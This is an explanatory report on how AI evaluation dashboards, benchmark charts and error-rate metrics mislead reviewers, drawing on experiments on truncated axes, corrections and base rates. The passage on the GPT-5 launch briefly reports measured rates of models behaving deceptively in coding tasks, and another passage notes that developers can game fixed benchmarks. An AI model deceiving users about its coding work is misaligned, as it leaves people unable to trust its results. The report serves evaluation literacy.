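# Explaining misleading metrics to reviewers of AI evaluation dashboards

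## What reviewers see on an evaluation dashboard and how it can mislead them

An evaluation dashboard is a page or report that shows the results of tests on AI systems as scores, charts, ranks or flags. Some dashboards are public, such as leaderboards that rank language models. Others stay inside one organisation and are used to make a single decision, such as whether a bank may offer its customers a chatbot. A reviewer is anyone who uses these results to judge or decide something about an AI system, including managers who approve a release, buyers, auditors and regulators.

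Most reviewers read a summary that someone else prepared instead of running the tests themselves. A summary can mislead them even when every number in it is correct. One remedy is an explanation, which here means any information that reviewers receive about how a metric or display can mislead, from one line of text to a redrawn chart. Experiments can test whether explanations correct reviewers' judgement. The answer probably depends on the problem, because a badly drawn chart and a misunderstood number mislead for different reasons.

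### What is on the page, and who reads it

Quériaux, Bachellery and colleagues (2026) describe VERA, a dashboard they built at BNP Paribas, a large French bank. A member of staff picks a language model and runs public benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) against it. VERA converts the results into scores between 0 and 1 for requirements such as privacy, toxicity and robustness, which follow a technical reading of the EU AI Act. The reviewer first sees a gauge that runs to 100, with coloured bands, and below it a table with the worst requirements at the top. The reviewer can open each row to see the benchmarks behind the score and one of the model's answers.

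Engineers at the bank run the tests, the model's owner and business managers approve the deployment, and compliance or risk staff supervise the process. Without a dashboard, an engineer brings a summary slide to the review meeting, and nobody there can see how the numbers were produced. In one review, somebody asked which benchmarks had produced a score of 0.50 for AI disclosure, the requirement that a model admit to being an AI. To answer, someone had to search a 209-line log for ten responses.

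Scores like that one are the basic material of any dashboard. Each is a single number for one system, on one test or a weighted set of tests. A comparison chart puts the scores of several systems side by side, usually as bars. A rank gives only a system's place in the order, which is less stable than it looks. *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026) reports that the order of models on LMArena, a leaderboard built on people's votes, varies substantially between categories of prompt and differs sharply in data processing and mathematics. Safety dashboards often add a flag rate, the share of cases in which a detector raised an alarm. Its meaning depends on the base rate, which is how common the thing being detected is among all the cases tested. Some reports restate the flag rate in natural frequencies, which are counts of cases, such as 80 of 100, instead of percentages or probabilities.

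People use these elements to make different decisions. *More than Marketing?* (2024), a study of practitioners, found that benchmark comparisons are used more often to decide against a model than in favor of one. A low score can stop a deployment, but a high score does not guarantee one. If that is typical, the more serious misreading is one that makes an adequate model look poor, since nobody may look at it again. Governments also use these scores, though less directly. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI*, a brief for policymakers, blames misguided policy and investment on companies that test models on narrow tasks and then claim broad abilities such as reasoning.

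Specialists can be misled too, although they know more about the faults. *The Trust Paradox* (2026) reports interviews with eight computer science researchers about leaderboards of language models. Seven recognised that developers can game a fixed benchmark, but the participants did not abandon leaderboards. Five wanted results broken down by task instead of one aggregate score. The sample is very small, but the pattern suggests that reviewers may already have plenty of general distrust but lack a way to judge how much weight to give a particular number. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) make a similar complaint in *Evaluation Cards*, that publicly reported results often lack the context readers need to compare them, which leaves interpretation to the people least well placed to do it.

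### False numbers, misleading displays and misleading metrics

A false number is a value that the test did not produce, such as one mistyped in a label. The only way to fix it is to publish the correct value, because advice on reading charts would not help a reviewer who has no other source for the figure.

In a misleading display, the numbers are correct but the chart or layout gives a wrong impression of them. Reviewers can in principle correct that impression, because the right values are already on the page or can be added.

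A misleading metric is a correctly computed number that readers misinterpret. *Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI* (Burnell, 2023) gives the example of a system that classified faces as male or female with 90% accuracy. It misclassified women with darker skin 34.7% of the time, but men with lighter skin only 0.8% of the time. The 90% figure is correct, but a buyer would be wrong to read it as the accuracy that any user can expect. A better chart of the same figure would not help, because the figure does not include the error rate for each group.

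The VERA dashboard gave three of the four models it evaluated a capability score of 0.800. This means that each model passed an internal threshold on four of five benchmarks, but reviewers could easily read it as 80% of answers correct. Quériaux and colleagues point out that the figure is not the model's published score on any of the benchmarks. A benchmark's name can also mislead. Reuel and colleagues trace the claim that GPT-5 achieves 0.994 on MATH, a benchmark of mathematics problems, to its accuracy on one part of one version of the benchmark. Scores also change with the scoring rule and the harness, which is the software and settings used to run a model on a test.

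The gauge at the top of VERA deserves a closer look, because it shows how a number can be correct, documented and still easy to misread. The gauge reports a "Trust Factor":

100 × (0.35 × cyber resilience + 0.25 × toxicity + 0.20 × privacy + 0.20 × robustness)

Llama 3.1 8B's four scores were 0.375, 0.750, 0.728 and 1.000, which combine to give 66.4. The full robustness check could not run on that installation, so a simpler one replaced it, and every model scored 1.000. The privacy score was also the same for all four models, because it came from a scan of synthetic bank documents that did not involve the model. These two scores contribute 34.6 of Llama's 66.4 points. More than half of the gauge reading would therefore stay the same if the engineers swapped Llama for any of the other three models, which can mislead a manager who uses the gauge to judge how far to trust Llama.

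Quériaux and colleagues disclose both constants, and they call the gauge a navigational summary, not a verdict. The interface also marks the substitute check in the table below the gauge, because someone in an earlier internal review mistook a substitute score for the result of the full test. The screen had presented the two identically. This is about the closest thing in the published record to a misreading observed in a real review of an AI system. It falls between the categories, because the reviewer misunderstood what the number measured but the fix was a change to the layout.

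Some test developers list such misreadings among their own risks. *AILuminate* (2025), which introduces a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, includes in its risk register users who do not read disclaimers, users who do not understand the visual representation of the scores, and scores shown without uncertainty. One listed mitigation is to test the design on the target users and revise it.

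### A worked example: 82% against 86%

Suppose model A solves 82 of 100 test tasks and model B solves 86. A dashboard draws the two scores as bars on a truncated axis, a vertical axis that starts above zero so that differences between bars look larger. If the axis starts at 80, A's bar is 2 units tall and B's is 6, so B's bar is three times as tall as A's.

Edward Tufte, an American statistician who writes about chart design, proposed a measure for this kind of distortion called the lie factor. It is the relative change shown in the graphic divided by the relative change in the data. From A to B, the bars grow by (6 − 2)/2, or 200%, while the scores grow by (86 − 82)/82, or about 4.9%, so the lie factor is about 41. For two bars, the formula reduces to the lower score divided by its distance from the bottom of the axis, here 82/2. The gap between the models doesn't affect the lie factor,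 but whoever sets the axis can change it. Starting the axis at 81 instead of 80 would double it.

Redrawing the bars from zero reduces the lie factor to 1, and the reviewer now sees two bars of nearly equal height. This corrects the display but doesn't establish whether B is the better model, which is presumably what the reviewer wanted to know.

The 100 tasks are a sample, and another 100 of the same kind would have given somewhat different scores. If the two runs are independent, the standard error of the gap is √(0.82 × 0.18/100 + 0.86 × 0.14/100), or about 5.2 points. The 95% interval is the gap plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, or 4 ± 10.1, which runs from about −6 to +14 points. The data are compatible with a large advantage for B or a modest advantage for A.

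| Axis starts at | Bar heights | Ratio of bars | Lie factor | 95% interval for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 2 and 6 | 3.00 | 41 | −6 to +14 points |
| 50 | 32 and 36 | 1.13 | 2.6 | −6 to +14 points |
| 0 | 82 and 86 | 1.05 | 1 | −6 to +14 points |

The last column never changes. Even when the chart is accurate, the metric can still mislead a reviewer. A reviewer who concludes from the chart that B is slightly better has mistaken a difference between two samples for a difference between two models.

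Both models usually take the same 100 tasks, so their runs are not independent. The interval can then be narrower, because only the tasks on which the models disagree carry information about the gap. Even so, the evidence that B is better is weak. In the case most favourable to B, B solves every task that A solves and four more. If the models were equally good, all four disagreements would favour the same model one time in eight (exact test, p = 0.125). Any other pattern of disagreement with the same totals gives weaker evidence. With independent runs, each model would need about 640 tasks for the interval around a 4-point gap to exclude zero.

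A leaderboard would still list B first and A second. Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, argue that ranks need their own confidence intervals, which they build by combining statistical tests between pairs of models. If the leaderboard had only A and B, and no test could distinguish them, each model's interval would cover both ranks.

The lie factor is also partly arbitrary. A reviewer who cares about failures might prefer a chart of error rates, 18% against 14%. Drawn from zero, those bars differ by 22%, while the bars for success differ by 5%, and neither chart is distorted. Because more than one chart can be accurate, experimenters have to say which one they used for comparison.

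The lie factor also describes only the drawing. A reviewer who reads the printed labels and ignores the bars may not be misled at all, so researchers have to compare people's judgements to find out whether a chart misleads them. The display effect is the average difference between judgements of a misleading display and of an accurate display of the same data. In an invented example, reviewers rate B's superiority on a scale from 0 to 100, and the average is 60 among those who see the truncated chart and 35 among those who see the full one, so the display effect is 25 points. Other reviewers read a sentence about the axis before they rate. If their averages are 45 for the truncated chart and 35 for the full one, their display effect is 10 points. The explanation effect is how much smaller the display effect is among reviewers who received the explanation, which here is 15 points.

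But suppose their averages are 45 for the truncated chart and 20 for the honest one. They are less impressed by both charts by the same amount, so the display effect is still 25. This is over-correction, distrust that spreads to accurate displays after an explanation or warning. A study that showed people only the truncated chart would have missed it and could have mistaken the lower average for success. Another question is whether the explanation produces transfer, meaning improvement on new displays it did not cover. The sentence about the axis might help with the next truncated axis but not with a chart that has some other fault.

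### The charts of the GPT-5 launch

OpenAI showed such a chart on August 7, 2025, in the livestream introducing its model GPT-5. One slide compared models on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software engineering tasks. FlowingData, a site about data visualisation, noted that the bars for 69.1% and 30.8% were the same height, and that the bar for 52.8% was taller than both. According to Kellogg (2025), in *Bluesky Thread*, 69.1% belonged to OpenAI's earlier model o3 and 30.8% to the older GPT-4o. GPT-5 had two values, 52.8% without "thinking" (extended reasoning before the answer) and 74.9% with it.

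This slide was misleading because its bars were the wrong heights, although its labels were right. A truncated axis could not have caused the error. Moving the start of an axis exaggerates gaps but keeps the bars in order, so it cannot make 69.1 level with 30.8. Viewers could have found the error by comparing each label with its bar, but not by checking where the axis starts.

Another slide showed how often models behaved deceptively in coding tasks. GPT-5's bar was labeled 50.0% and o3's 47.4%, yet PC Gamer's *OpenAI's performance charts in the GPT-5 launch video are such a mess* describes o3's bar as roughly three times as high. OpenAI later corrected GPT-5's rate to 16.5%. Since 47.4 is about 2.9 times 16.5, the bars were right and GPT-5's label was wrong. Someone who trusted the printed figures over the bars, as one should on the SWE-bench slide, would have concluded that GPT-5 deceived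 slightly more often than o3, when its corrected rate was about a third of o3's.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the affair a "mega chart screwup", as Futurism's *Off the Charts* reports. He blamed it on tired people working late, according to Tech.co's *OpenAI Apologizes for ‘Mega Chart Screwup’ from GPT-5 Launch*. The company corrected the charts on its website, but PC Gamer found the original video, with the faulty charts, still online afterwards.

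After the bars were corrected, a question remained about which tasks the scores covered. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* (2025) notes that all its SWE-bench runs used a fixed subset of 477 of the 500 tasks. PC Gamer reports that observers compared GPT-5's 74.9% with the 74.5% of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and asked about the missing 23 tasks. Those tasks could have changed which model scored higher. GPT-5 would have scored about 71% on the full set if it had failed all 23, and about 76% if it had solved them all, and Claude's score falls within that range. Even setting the missing tasks aside, the 0.4-point gap is small compared with the sampling error of a single score on 477 tasks, which is roughly 4 points either way. Even the corrected chart therefore could not show a reviewer which model was better at software engineering.

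The episode is good evidence that such errors get past a leading company and reach a large audience. It does not show how many viewers came away with a wrong belief or whether the correction reached them, and experiments are needed to find out.

### Three grades of evidence

Experiments on explanations differ in how near they come to a reviewer at a dashboard, and it helps to sort them by that distance:

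1. Trials on AI evaluation results, in which people judge AI systems from scores, charts or reports of tests.
2. Trials on choosing between models from charts, where the decision resembles a reviewer's but the display is simpler than a dashboard and the models may be, say, statistical forecasts.
3. Trials on charts or statistics in general, with material such as sales figures, news graphics or medical tests.

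The grades measure how far a study's findings apply to dashboard reviewers, not the quality of the study. A large randomised trial on news graphics can be much better science than a small study on AI scores, but may still not show whether the result holds for a compliance officer who has a deadline and knows the vendor.

The most important evidence would be a randomised trial that gave some reviewers of an AI evaluation dashboard an explanation of a misleading metric or display, withheld it from others, and compared their judgements. As of October 2026, no such trial appears to have been published, though a small or recent one could exist. Two studies come close in different ways.

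Quériaux and colleagues had ten people at the bank answer six factual questions about a completed evaluation from its raw files, then six matched questions using the VERA dashboard. They got 27 of 60 right from the files and 42 of 60 on the dashboard. The gain was largest when they counted how many requirements fell into each band, because the dashboard already sorts requirements that way. Correct answers to that question rose from 1 in 10 to 9 in 10. When they counted how many benchmarks had run, correct answers fell from 7 to 3, because the dashboard groups benchmarks under requirements. None of the participants received an explanation of how a score might mislead. Everyone used the dashboard second, so practice may account for part of the gain. Nine of the ten were AI researchers, and the only other participant showed no benefit. The paper's abstract reports without qualification that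 the time per question fell from 56 to 30 seconds, although the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.064).

In *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias*, Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built FairAware, a dashboard that shows how fairly an algorithm suggests job vacancies to different groups. Each of its four fairness metrics has a one-sentence explanation, an example, a strength and a limitation. Seventy people without technical training, half of them human resources staff and half job seekers, used it after a tutorial of about nine minutes. Most correctly identified the most disadvantaged group, even though the median score on a test of understanding was about 40% before the tasks and 43% after them. How well people felt they understood tracked their prior familiarity with the subject, not their test results. Since everyone had the explanations, the study can't show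 whether they helped.

For some metrics, an explanation may help reviewers little. *The Deterministic Horizon*, Guo's (2026) doctoral thesis at the University of Hong Kong, argues mathematically that no single score can diagnose a multi-stage retrieval pipeline (a system that looks up documents and then writes an answer from them). Diagnosis takes at least as many independent metrics as there are stages. This is a theorem about metrics and involves no reviewers. If it holds, an explanation can warn a reviewer who has only one score that it will not locate a failure, but the reviewer would need more metrics to find the failure.

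Evidence on the effect of explanations themselves has to come mostly from trials on choosing between models and on charts or statistics in general. How well it applies to dashboards depends on what makes the dashboard misleading. A truncated axis affects how readers see bars in much the same way whether the bars show sales or benchmark scores, so findings about distorted bars have a fair chance of applying. Chart findings are less likely to apply to misleading metrics, because the effect of these metrics depends on what the reader believes the number measures, and beliefs about "capability" or "toxicity" have no close counterpart in a sales chart.

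## Explaining a distorted chart before or after reviewers read it

People can counter a distorted chart by warning readers beforehand, marking the distortion on the chart, or correcting the impression afterwards. Researchers have tested all three approaches, mostly on truncated axes and mostly with adults recruited online. Participants judged health statistics, company profits, bird counts and share prices, but none judged an AI system.

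### Two stages of reading a chart

Wijnker, Smeets and colleagues (2022), in *Debunking strategies for misleading bar charts*, draw on earlier work on how people understand graphs to describe chart reading in two stages. Readers first take in the shapes automatically and form a rough judgement, for example that one bar is much taller than the other. They then check the labels and axis values, more slowly and deliberately, and refine that judgement. They may repeat both stages several times, or stop after the first if they are in a hurry. Even careful readers find the first impression hard to revise, and people who recall a chart later tend to rely more on how it looked than on its values.

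In the earlier example of models that scored 82 and 86, the reader sees in the first stage that one bar is three times as tall as the other. In the second stage, the reader learns that the axis starts at 80 and the gap is four points. The reader then has to replace the first finding with the second, which takes some effort and some confidence about which to believe.

The same conflict can arise even when the axis is drawn correctly. *The Pictorial–Semantic–Task Framework for Understanding Graph Comprehension*, a theoretical paper from 2026, gives the example of a steeply rising line that looks like growth until the reader notices that the axis is labelled "Errors". A dashboard that puts accuracy next to a flag rate could easily cause this mistake, because a tall bar is good for accuracy but may be bad for the flag rate.

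If the account is right, a sentence about the axis can help only in the second stage. The unchanged bars still give the reader an exaggerated impression, which the reader has to correct deliberately for each chart. The sentence should therefore reduce the display effect without removing it, and should help least when people are short of time. A redrawn chart changes what the reader sees in the first stage, so it should work immediately and with little effort. Wijnker and colleagues present this idea as speculation and built their experiment around it. A redrawn chart might also help less with the next misleading chart, because it corrects one picture without giving the reader a rule to apply to others.

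### Teaching readers in advance

In five studies reported in *Truncating Bar Graphs Persistently Misleads Viewers* (Yang, Vargas Restrepo and colleagues, 2021), people judged the differences in bar graphs to be larger when the axis did not start at zero. Teaching some participants about truncated axes just before they rated the graphs reduced this effect but did not remove it.

This was a favourable test because the participants had just learned about the exact fault they were about to see, and they had nothing to do but look at graphs. A reviewer is more likely to have read the advice in a user guide some months earlier, and will be thinking about the vendor, the price and the deadline as well as the axis. But a reviewer also has a reason to get the answer right, which people rating graphs for a study mostly lack. It is hard to say which difference matters more.

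Yang and colleagues also report that 83.5% of participants across the five studies showed the effect. Some may have shown it by chance, because ratings are noisy and a person unaffected by truncation will still rate the truncated graphs a little higher about half the time. If the 83.5% are the people whose average rating was higher for truncated graphs, and they include everyone who was really affected, then about 67% were affected and half of the remaining 33% rated truncated graphs higher by chance. If noise hid the effect in some people, the true share is higher. So a cautious estimate is that truncation affects roughly two thirds of readers.

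Scores on a test of graph literacy did not predict how strongly truncation affected a person, and even PhD students in quantitative fields were susceptible. This fits the two-stage account, in which skill helps people read the labels but doesn't prevent the impression the bars give. An organisation therefore can't assume that choosing reviewers who are good with charts will solve the problem.

Earlier research on false news reports found a similar pattern. People often keep relying on a claim after it has been retracted, even when they remember the retraction. *Explicit warnings reduce but do not eliminate the continued influence of misinformation* (2010) reports that a detailed warning about this tendency, given at the start, reduced people's reliance on the retracted claim but did not eliminate it. The experiments tested false statements in text, so the parallel with distorted charts is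 loose, but they suggest that the partial success of warnings is not limited to bar charts.

### Marking the distortion on the chart

A dashboard designer might prefer to put the warning where nobody can miss it. Chart designers have proposed several ways to do this, such as a visible break in the bars and the axis, a torn-paper edge at the bottom, or bars that fade out towards the baseline. Correll, Bertini and Franconeri (2020), in *Truncating the Y-Axis*, tested versions of the broken axis and the fading bars in crowd-sourced experiments. Each participant rated many charts on a five-point scale for how severe or important the differences in the data were. Before the real trials, everyone saw eight charts covering the full range of slopes and truncation levels, to give them a shared sense of what a large difference looked like.

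Truncation raised the ratings on every design, including those that marked it. Correll and colleagues report in the paper's first version, from 2019, that the effect persisted even among viewers who knew the axes were truncated. The marks show that part of the scale is missing, but the visible parts of the bars keep the same exaggerated proportions. A note such as "axis starts at 80" under a dashboard chart presumably has the same weakness, although the experiments didn't test that exact note.

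These ratings can also be interpreted differently, because participants rated how important a difference seemed, and a chart's designer can reasonably influence that. If the axis runs from 80 to 90, a reader may infer that someone who knows the subject thinks a few points matter, and that inference is sometimes correct. Correll and colleagues accept much of this. They reject a sharp line between deceptive and truthful axes, and advise designers to decide what size of difference is meaningful and draw the chart accordingly.

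They discuss two published charts that show why. Fox News drew tax rates of 35% and 39.6% on an axis that started at 34, which made the second bar 5.6 times as tall as the first. By the formula in the worked example, the lie factor is 35. *National Review*, an American magazine, published a chart of global temperature whose axis started at zero degrees Fahrenheit, which made a century of warming look like a nearly level line. Tableau (2020), the charting-software company where Correll worked, calls people who condemn every truncated axis "the Anathemists", and the temperature chart is a good argument against their view. AI scores near the top of a scale raise the same problem. A model that solves 99% of tasks fails half as often as one that solves 98%, but bars drawn from zero would almost hide the difference.

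Long and Kay (2024), in *To Cut or Not To Cut*, made the question more precise by asking people for answers that could be right or wrong. Participants saw two years of monthly profits drawn as pairs of bars. Truncation made little or no difference to those who estimated the gap between two bars or said which of two gaps was larger. Others judged percentage growth, and they did about as well on truncated charts as on full ones, except when truncation reversed the order of the visible growth rates, where they very likely did worse.

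An example with AI scores shows how that reversal happens. Suppose a vendor's new model raises the score on a coding test from 80 to 90 and on a mathematics test from 60 to 66. Coding improved more, both in points (10 against 6) and in relative terms (12.5% against 10%). On an axis that starts at 50, the coding bars are 30 and 40 units tall and the mathematics bars are 10 and 16. The coding bar now grows by a third and the mathematics bar by 60%, so a reader who compares heights will pick the wrong test. The reversal begins once the axis starts above a certain point:

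(80 × 6 − 60 × 10) / (6 − 10) = 30

If the axis starts below 30, the bars exaggerate both improvements but keep them in the right order. The 10-point gap looks larger than the 6-point gap wherever the axis starts.

These results make the display effect look less like plain misreading. Many people who rate a four-point gap as large on a truncated chart could probably read off the four points if asked. Their mistake, if any, is in judging how much four points should matter. A reviewer deciding whether to pay more for model B has to make that judgement, and an explanation of how axes work provides only part of what they need. They would also need to know what a four-point difference has meant in practice, or at least how much the score varies between runs.

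### Correcting the impression afterwards

Wijnker and colleagues studied corrections shown after the misleading chart, as a fact-checker's would be. They recruited 441 adults in the United States through Prolific, a platform for paid research participants. The sample was representative in age, gender and ethnicity but better educated than the population. Each chart had a neutral headline and compared two bars that differed by 10 to 20%, using World Health Organization data on subjects such as air pollution. Participants marked the size of the difference on a line from "very small" to "very big", and the researchers converted each mark to a score from 0 to 100.

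Everyone first rated eight charts, four of them with truncated axes. Half the participants saw the truncated version of a chart that the other half saw in its accurate version. Each participant then saw the four truncated charts again with one type of correction, assigned at random:

- an accurate alternative, which presented the same data in an undistorted chart;
- a visual cue, meant to prompt readers to use what they know about graphs;
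- a text cue with the same purpose;
- a text warning that the chart might be deceptive.

They rated these corrected charts and then eight new charts without corrections, again half accurate and half truncated. A week later, 400 of them came back and rated the original eight charts and another eight new ones, all without corrections.

For new charts, the researchers used a "misled score", which is a participant's rating of a truncated chart minus the median rating that other participants gave the accurate version. This is close to the display effect, calculated for each participant.

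| Charts | Measure | Before correction | At or just after correction | One week later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same truncated charts | Change in rating | – | −12 | −6 |
| New truncated charts | Misled score | 32 | 28 | 28 |

All of these changes were statistically significant, but they were modest compared with the effect of truncation, which had initially raised ratings by about 32 points. Participants lowered their ratings by an average of 12 points while they could see a correction. A week later, they rated the same truncated charts, now without corrections, only 6 points below the starting level. Even if the corrections caused that whole drop, most of the exaggeration remained. On new charts, the misled score fell by about an eighth.

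The accurate alternative produced a significantly larger drop at the moment of correction than the other three formats, which did not differ significantly from one another. The two-stage account predicts this result, but the comparison is less impressive than it sounds because people in that group had an accurate chart in front of them when they gave their rating, and the experiment had already shown that people give accurate charts lower ratings. The result confirms that an accurate chart gives people a better impression of the data than a distorted chart with a note attached, but it doesn't show that seeing the accurate chart changes how they later read the distorted one.

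A week later, when everyone saw the original truncated charts again, the four formats no longer differed significantly. This doesn't show that they are equally good. With about 100 people in each group and a standard deviation of about 20 points, a comparison of two groups is uncertain by roughly 5.5 points either way, so the study might have missed a remaining advantage for one format nearly as large as the average effect of 6 points.

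The text cue did best on new charts immediately after the corrections, as one would expect if words carry over to another chart more easily than a redrawn picture does. The advantage was small and was gone a week later. The researchers had not planned the immediate comparison, so it needs repeating before anyone designs a dashboard around it.

This experiment also tested the easiest kind of transfer, since the new charts had different subjects but the same fault, a truncated axis under two bars. In a related study from 2026, *Debunking misleading graphs effectively*, many more vocationally educated young adults noticed the truncated axis after a correction, but none ever mentioned the distortion caused by 3D effects.

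How much it matters that a correction fades depends on when the reviewer decides. If the dashboard is open at the approval meeting, its owner can replace the misleading chart with an accurate one, and reviewers don't have to remember a correction. If managers saw the misleading chart on a slide last week and vote today, they rely on their memory of it, and a correction emailed in between may have lost half its effect.

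### The missing control group

The experiment had no group that rated the same series of charts without corrections. Wijnker and colleagues argue that it did not need one, because the ratings before the corrections served as the baseline. That baseline is not enough, because several things besides the corrections could have changed the ratings.

People may adjust their use of the scale as they go. Someone who has never seen these charts has little idea what deserves a rating of 80, and after a dozen of them may settle on lower numbers for everything. This may have happened in the paper's study, since ratings of the accurate charts also fell after the corrections. The researchers interpret this drop as general caution, which would be over-correction, and compare it to earlier findings that warnings about misinformation make people more reserved about true information too. But ratings would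 have fallen in the same way if participants had simply become used to the task. Separating the two explanations would require a comparison group that rated the charts without seeing any correction.

The main result depends on the size of this drop. If ratings of accurate charts had also fallen by 6 points after a week, the display effect would not have changed and the explanation effect would have been zero. The researchers note the drop from their plots but do not test it, so the 6-point change on the original charts may overstate what the corrections achieved.

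The misled score avoids part of this difficulty. Other participants rated the accurate versions of the new charts at the same point in the study, so a general fall in ratings would mostly cancel out. But the researchers made corrected versions for only eight of their 24 chart subjects, so the charts at the start all covered those eight and the new charts covered the other 16. If truncation exaggerated differences a little less in the new charts, the score would have fallen from 32 to 28 without any learning. A control group that saw the same charts in the same order would also have shown whether this happened.

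The paper also reports larger effects among the people who most need help, the 336 participants whom the truncated charts had clearly misled at the start. Their ratings fell by 16 points at correction and were still 10 points down a week later. Some of the extra improvement is probably regression to the mean. The researchers picked these participants for their high first ratings, and people picked that way tend to score lower on a second measurement even without a correction.

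None of these objections undermines the comparison between the four formats, because participants were randomly assigned to a correction and any drift would have affected every group alike. It is still uncertain how much better any correction is than none. The lesson in the studies by Yang and colleagues supports the view that explanations have some effect, so drift is unlikely to account for the whole change.

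### A trial that seemed to find no effect

In the same year, a partly overlapping group of researchers reached a conclusion that appears to contradict all of this. In *Misleading graphs in context*, Driessen, Vos and colleagues (2022) concluded that truncated charts may mislead people less than experts fear. They showed American adults a line chart of the growing population of the "Bluebeak", an invented bird in Denmark, with either a full or a truncated axis. Half the participants read that the bird was endangered, and the other half read that it was an invasive species damaging the ecosystem. Everyone then rated the situation from very bad to very good and estimated the percentage increase in the population. The analysis covered 247 people.

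The abstract reports that the truncated axis had no significant effect on opinions or on estimates. The average estimates give a different impression:

| Story | Full axis | Truncated axis |
|---|---|---|
| Invasive bird | 21.5% | 29.2% |
| Endangered bird | 17.3% | 28.4% |

The correct answer was about 16%. On average, estimates were slightly too high among people who saw the full axis and more than 12 points too high among those who saw the truncated one. In an analysis that leaves out graph literacy, Driessen and colleagues find that truncation raised estimates by 9.1 percentage points (95% interval 5.9 to 12.4). They write that this effect "vanishes" when they include graph literacy.

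It probably didn't vanish. Their fuller model lets the effect of truncation depend on a person's score in a short literacy test that runs from 0 to 4. In that model, truncation raises the estimate by

5.68 + 1.96 × literacy score

percentage points. The non-significant figure in the paper is the 5.68, which is the effect for somebody who scored zero. The average score was about 1.7, so the model has little information about people at zero, and the interval there is very wide, from −6.9 to 18.2. For a person with an average score, the formula gives about 9.1 points, the same as the simpler analysis. Adding literacy changed the question that the coefficient answers and left the effect for a typical reader where it was.

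The researchers also suggest that the problem affects only people with low graph literacy. The model does not support this, since the estimated effect rises slightly with literacy and the rise is far from significant. Yang and colleagues likewise found that graph literacy did not predict the size of the effect.

The result on opinions is harder to interpret. Unsurprisingly, people judged the recovery of an endangered species more favourably than the spread of a pest, by 1.86 points on a five-point scale. In the simpler analysis, the truncated axis moved judgements by only 0.25 points. An exaggerated increase ought to make the recovery look better and the spread look worse, so pooling the two stories would partly cancel those effects. But judgements became slightly more favourable in both stories, which suggests that the question did not capture the exaggeration very well.

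The trial's lesson for dashboards, which differs from its headline, is that a distorted chart can change people's estimate of a number but have little effect on their verdict. The verdict depends mostly on what they believe about the subject, so a compliance officer who already distrusts a vendor may reject its model however the axis is drawn. An experiment on reviewers would need to measure both their estimates and their decisions, since an explanation could correct the estimates without changing the decisions.

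### Adding context to a selective chart

A chart can also mislead by leaving out data. A vendor can plot its own product accurately, on a fair axis, and describe it as one of the best available without showing any others. Redrawing the axis would not help, because the other products would still be missing.

Nadib, Kogan and colleagues (2026), in *Guardrail Selection in Line Charts to Contextualize Persuasive Visualizations*, tested a remedy for this by adding five grey dashed lines to a chart to show how comparable items had done. The analysis covered 487 people recruited online, who saw either share prices or countries' COVID-19 cases. In the share scenario, a financial adviser recommended a share as "one of the best investments", although it had performed worse than about 65% of the companies in the index. In the COVID-19 scenario, a colleague praised the pandemic policy of a country whose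 record was similarly mediocre. Each participant saw one chart without context lines and two charts with different kinds of lines.

The lines helped people see slightly better where the share or country really stood. On a scale from 0 to 100, their average error in estimating its rank fell by 3.25 points for shares and 5.3 points for countries. Participants' sense that they had enough context to decide rose much more, by about 1.5 points on a seven-point scale, and their trust in the chart rose by about half a point.

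The rise in trust is a mixed result. A chart with comparisons deserves more trust than one without, but the caption made the same exaggerated claim in every version, and a vendor might add a few grey lines just to make its chart more credible. Lines for randomly chosen items raised trust and the sense of context about as much as carefully chosen ones did, but for shares, the carefully chosen lines reduced the error in rank by a further 4.2 points on average.

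One method of choosing comparison lines had a language model pick similar items, such as neighbouring countries with similar populations. In the COVID-19 scenario, participants trusted these lines more than random ones, but they judged the country's rank less accurately with them than with no lines. Similar countries can all do unusually well or badly, in which case the middle of the group is far from the middle of the world ranking.

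This trial changed the chart without teaching people about selective charts, and it did not check whether they became more careful with later charts that had no lines. It is still the closest of these experiments to a familiar problem with AI evaluations, in which a vendor compares its model with three rivals it chose. The results suggest that dashboard owners should add the spread of all tested models, for example as percentiles, and be wary of adding only the model's "peers". Reviewers may well prefer the peers. When Nadib and colleagues let participants choose the most useful chart, similar items and percentile-based examples were about equally popular, whether the question was about performance among peers or overall.

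## Explaining error rates when failures are rare

An accurate chart of error rates can still mislead, because what the rates mean depends on how common failures are. The problem is worst on safety dashboards, where nearly all of a model's answers are harmless and the tests are meant to find the few that aren't. Even if a detector catches most of the harmful answers and flags only a small share of the harmless ones, almost all the answers it flags may be harmless.

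### The two-by-two table

Suppose a grader, here a program that flags AI answers as harmful, checks 100,000 answers, of which 100 are harmful. It flags 80% of the harmful answers and 10% of the harmless ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless | 9,990 | 89,910 | 99,900 |
| Total | 10,070 | 89,930 | 100,000 |

Machine learning researchers call this table a confusion matrix. In their vocabulary a flag is a "positive", so the 80 harmful answers that the grader caught are true positives and the 9,990 harmless answers that it flagged are false positives. The 20 it missed are false negatives, and the remaining 89,910 are true negatives. Most of the usual metrics come from these four counts:

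- The true positive rate, also called sensitivity or recall, is the share of harmful answers that the grader flags: 80/100, or 80%.
- The false positive rate is the share of harmless answers that it flags: 9,990/99,900, or 10%.
- Precision is the share of flags that are correct: 80/10,070, or 0.8%.
- Accuracy is the share of all answers that it sorts correctly: (80 + 89,910)/100,000, or 90%.

Some dashboards also show balanced accuracy, the average of the true positive rate and the share of harmless answers that the grader leaves alone (specificity). For this grader, it is (80% + 90%)/2, or 85%. A reviewer who sees 85% and 90% on a dashboard would probably expect most flags to be right, but more than 99 in 100 flags are false alarms. The grader flags about 10% of answers, so a manager who mistakes this flag rate for the share of harmful answers will overestimate that share a hundredfold.

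Precision is so low because there are 999 harmless answers for every harmful one, so even a modest false positive rate produces far more false alarms than there are harmful answers to find. If π is the base rate, the share of answers that are harmful, then

precision = (π × true positive rate) / (π × true positive rate + (1 − π) × false positive rate)

The next table keeps the grader the same and changes only the base rate.

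| Share of answers that are harmful | Precision | Balanced accuracy | Accuracy | Accuracy of a grader that flags nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 88.9% | 85% | 85.0% | 50.0% |
| 10% | 47.1% | 85% | 89.0% | 90.0% |
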